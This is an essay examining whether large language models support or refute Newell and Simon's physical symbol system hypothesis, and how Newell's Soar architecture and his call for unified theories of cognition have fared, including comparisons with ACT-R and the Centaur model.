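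Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how symbols get their meaning. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain his "grounding problem" with the example of someone who looks up a word in a dictionary of an unknown language and finds only more unknown words, never the things they refer to. Nilsson called this kind of objection a misunderstanding, because the hypothesis already requires grounding. He was right about the wording, since the hypothesis defines designation to include affecting objects in the world. But Newell and Simon modeled designation on list processing, a programming technique in which a symbol holds the address of another list. Colleagues kept asking them where the data were, but there were only symbols designating other symbol structures, which is uncomfortably close to the dictionary example. The hypothesis requires a link to the world but doesn't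 explain how a machine acquires one.

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots that challenged the claim that general intelligence requires symbol manipulation. They had no central model of their surroundings. Each had layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, connected fairly directly to its sensors and motors. One roamed the laboratory's offices collecting empty soda cans. Nilsson replied to such work that mindless constructions produce only mindless behaviour. This was a good answer to Brooks, because a can-collecting robot is not generally intelligent and so cannot be a counterexample to the claim.

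### Are language models symbol systems?

It is a much weaker answer to large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and transforms the vectors using billions of learned weights, rather than rules written by people. These models now prove important theorems, as the matrix multiplication result shows, and write software. They do not yet act appropriately in "any real situation", particularly a physical one, but few people would call their behaviour mindless.

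On one reading, large language models refute the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls them "purely connectionist", in contrast to Soar, the symbol system that Newell helped build to model the mind. This reading depends on Newell and Simon's original definition, under which the system itself must store expressions and operate on them. The hypothesis can fail on that definition. But Newell and Simon also wrote that an intelligent system would prove to be a symbol system "upon analysis", so the weights don't settle the matter until someone finds out what the network does with them.

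In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. They argued that neural networks would either fail to reproduce this regularity or succeed by implementing a symbol system. Research on trained networks gives some support to the second possibility. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which language models attach matching tags, in the form of vectors, to an entity and its attributes. In a text about two people and their home cities, for instance, such tags would link each person to the right city. Other networks, trained on an artificial task, learned to use their vectors as a memory with addresses. Newell and Simon had given the memory address as a clear physical example of a symbol that designates something.

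These mechanisms still fall well short of the original conditions, which require that any symbol can designate any expression and that the system can alter expressions freely. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that the circuits researchers find are often brittle. For example, a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence fails when the syntax changes slightly. They expect the truth to lie somewhere between networks that implement symbol systems and networks that make symbols unnecessary. The claim that intelligence requires symbol manipulation, as originally defined, is therefore in serious doubt, although nobody has yet refuted it.

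Griffiths and colleagues also weaken the older evidence from psychology. Scientists had inferred that people use symbols because people combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn from few examples. Neural networks now do similar things. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. The comparison is imperfect because language models train on trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million. The networks also learned from language, mathematics and computer code, which are symbolic systems that people made. Griffiths and colleagues therefore suggest that symbols describe the problems a mind has to solve, while something closer to a neural network solves them, which departs from Newell and Simon's claim that the mechanism itself is symbolic.

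The opposite reading is that language models confirm the hypothesis. The simplest argument for this is that they run on digital computers, which are symbol systems. This argument counts anything a computer can run as a symbol system, so no program could be a counterexample. It also drops the architectural assertion, which Newell and Simon thought was the new part of the hypothesis.

A better version of the argument is based on the tokens. A model that reasons in writing produces expressions, keeps them in view and builds on them. If it writes a program and runs it, it has designated a process and interpreted it. If it can also store its work in files, the model, text and tools together come close to meeting the conditions in Newell and Simon's lecture. It is harder to say whether the model's words designate things in the world. Millière and Buckner report that some philosophers think the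 words inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text, while others think they have none. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that the models circumvent the grounding problem. Newell and Simon required less than most of these philosophers do. By their definition, a model that can find and change a file designates the file. The hypothesis could still fail under this definition if a network did equally well without writing anything down or using tools.

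The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long wanted "neurosymbolic" AI that combines neural networks with explicit symbol manipulation, argues that the tools make much of the difference. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he cited a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4. It showed that more training computation brought diminishing returns on a hard general examination, while access to tools raised the score sharply. He also cited the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Apple researchers found that models broke down at eight discs when they could not use code, and another group got much better results by letting them use it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus said that Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957, but granted that many people also fail with eight discs.

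Marcus later made the same case about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. Leaked source code showed a component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, much of it ordinary if-then logic. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. The leak shows only that the product contains conventional code, as nearly all software does. Testing his conclusion would require running the same model with and without that code, and then the same code with a weaker model.

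Other researchers reject the whole approach. According to Scientific American, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, told *Nature* that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Results without tools are a stronger reply. In July 2025, the same month as Marcus's essay on Grok 4, an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without running code. There is also some doubt about what results with tools prove. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) acknowledges in a footnote that people can debate whether a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic in the same way as a dedicated logic solver.

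Even if Marcus is right, his view only partly supports Newell's. He thinks that neither neural networks nor classical AI is enough alone, so he accepts that symbols are needed but denies that they are sufficient in practice.

Rosenbloom, who built Soar with Newell and John Laird, takes another approach and redefines the symbol. In his 2023 proposal, a symbol is an atom, which contains no smaller atoms and is distinct from other atoms. It need not designate anything, and it can carry a number, so a node in a neural network counts as a symbol with its activation attached. In his example, a row of six input nodes jointly designates the word "Allen", and a link between two nodes designates the process of multiplying by the link's weight. He proposes that "hybrid" symbol systems of this kind are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, so the success of neural networks becomes evidence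 for the hypothesis.

Rosenbloom says he chose his definition to avoid the question of whether neural networks have symbols in the traditional sense, which he considers "unresolvable" without more evidence. But the definition makes it very hard to refute the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system, because almost any machine, including the robots that Brooks built to do without symbols, has distinct parts that a theorist could call atoms. Rosenbloom mentions one possible exception, an intelligence that depends on quantum effects, but adds that researchers have already given some thought to quantum symbol systems.

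## Soar and the case for a unified theory of cognition

The claim that intelligence is symbol manipulation does not explain how the human mind in particular works. Newell's programme for explaining that began with a complaint about psychology. In 1972 he had to comment on the papers at a symposium of experimental psychologists whose work he admired, and he could not fit their results together. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972) lists 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and studied, and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as nature versus nurture. Newell thought that thirty more years of this work might produce another hundred phenomena and forty questions, but he doubted that they would add up to a science of the mind.

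One of Newell's examples was an experiment in which people hear different items in each ear. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then the other than to alternate between them. Psychologists had argued about the reason for 18 years, in hundreds of papers, and *Science* had just published another explanation. Newell was confident that this one would not settle the matter either.

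Newell thought such disputes dragged on because people can do the same task by different methods, and an experimenter who doesn't know which method a subject used can always propose a new one. Averaging over methods makes this worse. David Klahr timed people counting a few dots at a glance, and each extra dot seemed to take 66 milliseconds, but the figure fell to 25 when he kept only one subject's trials without eye movements. Psychologists also left out the control structure, the part of a program that determines which operation comes next, so a theorist could assemble a different model for every task.

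Newell suggested three remedies. The first was to write complete programs that perform the experimental task, a stricter demand than the 1958 forecast that psychological theories would become programs. The second was to study everything involved in one complex task, such as chess. He praised a thesis on mental multiplication (17 × 638, for example) that measured the time for each step in separate small experiments instead of adjusting the model until it fitted. The third was to build a single program that could take the instructions for many different laboratory tasks and carry them out, or one that could take an intelligence test.

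Newell ended by conceding that psychologists might succeed without changing anything. He said that by 1992, the year he had picked for his retirement, they might have "homed in to the essential structure of the mind".

### One mind, one theory

Newell followed the third remedy. *In Pursuit of Mind* dates chunking to 1981, the start of Soar to 1982, and its treatment of impasses to 1983. In 1987 he gave the William James Lectures at Harvard, which became his 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*.

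The book's argument starts from the observation that "a single system (mind) produces all aspects of behavior". The same person reads the instructions, remembers them, decides and presses the key, so a theory of memory alone can easily rely on something the rest of the mind could not supply. Newell also thought psychologists had enough data for a unified theory. In his *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992), he wrote of a "massive number of high-quality regularities", along with many small theories that each explained a few of them. A theory that had to fit all the regularities at once would be far more constrained than one built for a single experiment.

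Such a theory would be a cognitive architecture. In *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird define an architecture as the fixed structure within which the mind's processing takes place. Knowledge, goals and methods vary between people and tasks, but the architecture stays the same. Theorists who know the architecture can work out which methods a person could use for a task and how long each would take, which was the discipline Newell had found missing in 1972.

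Newell presented Soar as an example of a unified theory and a candidate, "not as the sole candidate", and wanted psychologists to build rivals. He was bolder about timing. According to the symposium booklet from Carnegie Mellon University, he wrote of unified theories, "I do not say they are here", but added that they were "within reach". In May 1992, two months before he died, he wrote in his invitation to the symposium that cognitive science still had "an immense distance to go".

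### How Soar works

Soar treats every task as movement through a problem space, which consists of the states a problem can be in and the operators that lead from one state to another. The original design stored all long-term knowledge as if-then rules called productions. A temporary working memory holds the current goal and situation.

Soar works in cycles. It first applies, in parallel, every production (rule) whose conditions match working memory. Some productions add facts about the situation, some propose operators, and some add preferences, such as ranking one operator above another. When no more productions match, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select an operator, which other productions then carry out. An ordinary rule-based program picks one rule and acts on it, whereas Soar's rules only contribute to the choice of operator. A programmer or a learning mechanism can therefore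 add a new consideration without rewriting the old ones.

When the preferences do not settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse. Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes three kinds. Soar may have no operator to propose, it may have several and no way to choose between them, or it may have selected one but lack the knowledge to carry it out. In each case Soar creates a subgoal to find the missing knowledge and works on it with the same cycle. A subgoal can also reach an impasse and lead to another subgoal. Soar therefore needs no separate module for planning.

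Suppose Soar controls a robot that is in a hall and has to reach the kitchen. Soar's productions propose two operators, going through the left door and going through the right, and nothing favours either one. This is an impasse, so Soar sets up a subgoal to choose between them. It simulates going left, which leads to an office with no other exit, and then going right, which leads to a dining room that opens into the kitchen. It adds a preference for the right door, which resolves the impasse, and the robot goes through that door.

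Chunking now stores the result. Soar traces back through the productions that led to the new preference and collects the facts from the original situation that they used. These become the conditions of a new production:

> If the goal is to reach the kitchen, the robot is in the hall, the left door leads only to an office, and the right door leads to a dining room that opens into the kitchen, then prefer the right door.

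In a simplified count, the first attempt took four cycles: one that failed, two simulations and a final choice. Next time, the new production, or chunk, acts along with the proposals, and Soar chooses in one cycle. No production tested the colour of the doors, so the chunk still works after someone repaints them. But a chunk also keeps any flaw in the reasoning it came from, so if no production tested whether the doors were locked, it will send the robot to a locked door too.

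### Comparisons with people

The précis lists the human behaviour that Newell tried to explain with Soar in the book, including quick responses to signals, typing, practice, number puzzles, syllogisms, following instructions and children learning how a balance beam tips. He acknowledged that the treatments "vary in depth and adequacy".

The most famous comparison concerns practice. In a 1963 experiment by Robert Seibel, people rested their fingers on ten keys and pressed the ones that matched whichever of ten lights came on. There were 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible patterns. Newell and Rosenbloom found in 1981 that one subject's response time roughly followed a power law, T = 12 × N^−0.32, where T is the time in seconds and N is the number of trials completed. This gives about 1.3 seconds after 1,000 trials and 0.4 after 40,000. Doubling the number of trials cuts the time by about 20% (2^−0.32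 ≈ 0.80), so each further 20% cut takes twice as many additional trials as the one before. Newell and Rosenbloom found similar curves for many other skills and called the regularity the power law of practice.

Chunking offers an explanation for why improvement slows with practice. A beginner deals with each light separately, then learns to respond to small groups as units. Two lights have only four patterns, which come up constantly, so a learner soon has a chunk for each. Five lights have 32 patterns and all ten have 1,023, so the larger chunks take much longer to learn.

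This is weaker evidence for Soar than it appears, because Newell and Rosenbloom devised chunking to explain the power law and only later made it Soar's way of learning. The law is also in doubt. *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), by Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort, found that an exponential curve usually fitted the records of individual learners better. Averaging exponential curves with different rates can produce something very close to a power law. Newell had warned about this kind of "spurious regularity" in 1972, using averaged learning curves as his example.

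A second comparison uses Saul Sternberg's memory task, in which people see a few digits and then say whether a test digit was among them. Each extra digit adds about 38 milliseconds to the response time. Newell estimated that deliberately choosing one operator takes about 100 milliseconds, but he meant this as an order of magnitude. The measured time is lower by a factor of 2.6, so it neither confirms the theory nor counts strongly against it.

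Soar also implies a rate of learning, which TECFA's teaching summary *Soar (A. Newell et al.)* gives as an average of 0.5 chunks per second. That is 28,800 new productions in a 16-hour day, or about 10 million a year. In 1990 nobody knew whether a program could hold so many without slowing to a halt. Laird reports that Soar's memories have since held millions to tens of millions of items while still responding in real time. At that rate of learning, tens of millions would cover a few years of a human life.

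### Was the original design enough?

The original Soar had one kind of long-term memory and one way of adding to it. *Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* states the assumption that "all long-term learning occurs by chunking". The claim was bold and testable, and Soar's developers have since abandoned it.

Soar had trouble learning facts early on. Chunking turns reasoning into rules, but someone who hears that the capital of Australia is Canberra has not reasoned their way to it. If Soar chunks the experience, "Canberra" becomes one of the rule's conditions, so the rule produces the answer only when the answer is already in working memory. Newell's group solved this in a roundabout way, by having Soar build possible answers from parts it already knew and learn which one to choose.

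Soar now has separate memories for facts and episodes. The episodic memory stores a snapshot of the current situation after each decision. Soar can also learn from rewards by adjusting numerical preferences, and a spatial and visual system lets it work with images and three-dimensional scenes. It still uses chunking, but Laird explains that it does not do so where numerical preferences determined the choice, because the same reasoning might give a different result next time.

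In the book, Newell listed constraints that any theory of the mind must satisfy and marked Soar "yes" or "no" on each. Laird repeated the exercise in 2022 for the nine that do not mainly concern biology and added a "partial" mark. He agreed with Newell that Soar behaves flexibly, pursues goals, works in real time, copes with detailed surroundings and uses symbols. He also agreed that it has no sense of self. He raised Newell's marks for language and for acting independently within a community from "no" to "partial".

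Laird lowered only one mark, changing learning from "yes" to "partial". Soar still has no automatic way to learn facts or categories of things it perceives, and Laird noted that Soar agents do not simply learn new tasks from scratch. He rated 15 capabilities, including some he added himself, and gave eight a "yes", five a "partial" and two a "no". Even so, he wrote that after 40 years "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing".

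The original design was therefore not enough, though impasses and the cycle of proposing, choosing and applying operators have survived. Commonsense knowledge, the other capability that Laird marked "no", seems to be the gap that language models can best fill. The Soar group's publication list includes a 2022 paper by James Kirk, Laird and others on prompting a language model for knowledge that an agent needs to learn a task.

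### Did psychology unify?

The first organised response came in 1992, when *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the précis with commentaries. In *Problem spaces, language and connectionism*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes doubted that problem spaces deserved so large a role. He suggested that the mind might consist of many modules, only a few of which use problem spaces, and that language learning was a strong candidate for a separate module. He found that "too many of the details are missing" from Newell's account, though he did not think it was particularly wrong. Earl Hunt and Duncan Luce made a broader criticism in the title of their commentary, "SOAR as a world view, not a theory". Newell replied to the commentators in *SOAR as a unified theory of cognition*.

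Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice raised a similar worry in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995). Behaviourists such as Clark Hull had already tried grand theories in the 1930s, hoping to derive all behaviour from a few laws of learning, and the attempt had collapsed. Cooper and Shallice argued that Newell had not shown how to avoid the same difficulties. They added that a program will not run until its author has specified every detail, including many that have nothing to do with psychology. When such a model fails to match human data, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the theory or in an incidental choice in the code. They did not conclude that unified theories were impossible, but their objection weakens Newell's hope that complete programs would settle disputes.

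Newell had also wanted others to develop rival theories, and many did. Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos, in a review of forty years of cognitive architectures, estimated that researchers had built about 300. The most influential in psychology is ACT-R, by John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon. In 2003 Anderson and Christian Lebiere turned Newell's list of constraints into a test with 12 criteria and used it to grade classical connectionism and their own theory, ACT-R. ACT-R did best on working at human speed, and connectionism did best on fitting the brain. Both did worst on explaining how the mind could have evolved. The two theories received the same spread of grades (one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst"), so neither came out ahead overall.

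The book's last chapter, "Along the Frontiers", has no forecasts with deadlines, but it ends with advice that can be compared with what happened later. Newell wanted researchers to develop many unified theories, build a community around each, and be willing to adopt other people's ideas and change the architecture radically. He also wanted shared databases of results against which all theories would have to be tested, and practical applications to support the work. Most of this happened, though the shared databases were much slower to appear. Soar's method for ranking memories by how recently and frequently they were used came from ACT-R, and Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in a large US military exercise.

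The architectures have also converged. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), also by Laird, finds that the two have much in common. In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed *A Standard Model of the Mind*, later renamed the common model of cognition, based on what Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's newer architecture, Sigma, had in common. This consensus model has a working memory connected to perception, action and two long-term memories, one for skills and one for facts, and it makes about one deliberate choice every 50 milliseconds. Soar, Newell's own candidate, had no separate memory for facts in 1990.

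Andrea Stocco and colleagues (2021) tested the model on brain scans of about 200 people doing seven kinds of task. Its pattern of connections accounted for the activity better than six alternatives did. This is encouraging, but the test concerned which brain regions influence which. A model could be right about that and wrong about productions or operators.

Agreement among the builders of three architectures is also far from agreement across psychology. Most experimental psychologists still study particular phenomena with models made for each one. In 2015 some cognitive modellers complained that their colleagues were using architectures to explain isolated findings, a habit Newell had wanted architectures to end. Newell's programme has so far failed on this claim, because the unified theories that exist have not unified the field.

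### Can one model cover many tasks?

The strongest evidence that a single model can cover many tasks comes from outside the Soar tradition. Marcel Binz and colleagues described a model called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and wrote each experiment out in ordinary language. The resulting dataset is very close to the shared database that Newell had asked for. They then added a small set of weights to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and trained those weights to predict what each participant did next.

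Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments where the team could compare them. Its average error on the team's measure was 0.44, against 0.56 for those models. This means that the typical probability assigned to the choice a person actually made was about 64% for Centaur and 57% for the other models (e^−0.44 and e^−0.56). Centaur also did well when the team changed the story around a task, and when they gave it a choice of three options after training it on two.

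Centaur's coverage far exceeds anything Newell achieved with Soar. But he wanted a theory that "posits a single system of mechanisms", and nobody can yet identify such mechanisms in Centaur's weights. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) showed that Centaur can also behave in ways no person could. It recalled up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven, and gave a reaction time of one millisecond. A theory of human memory would explain why people forget. Centaur had learned to imitate the effects of human limits in the experiments it trained on, but it did not have those limits.

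Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University found that when they replaced the instructions for a task with a simple order to pick a particular option, Centaur often continued to choose as the original participants had. It seems to have relied partly on statistical patterns in the transcripts. Newell's third remedy called for one program that could take the instructions for each task, and on this evidence Centaur does not reliably do so.

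Binz and colleagues see Centaur partly as a tool for finding explanations. In one experiment on choosing between products, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simple, readable model did not. They used these to revise the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. This worked well for that experiment, but it produced a small theory of one task, the kind of theory that prompted Newell's complaint.

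Language models also show that a program can perform many tasks without explaining how people perform them. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of the Wechsler adult intelligence test, one of the two tests Newell had suggested, and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. Newell would have wanted a program that also made the mistakes people usually make on the test.

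Soar's ideas may have more of a future in engineering. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared the mechanisms of ten older architectures with those of recent language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. They examined 42 systems built around particular mechanisms and found that many now store skills, manage their memories and recover from failures, often with no documented influence from the older work. None of the systems had Soar's full combination, in which the program identifies the kind of impasse, works on it in a separate subgoal and compiles the solution into a rule for next time. Fan and Lan propose experiments to test whether adding this combination would improve an agent.
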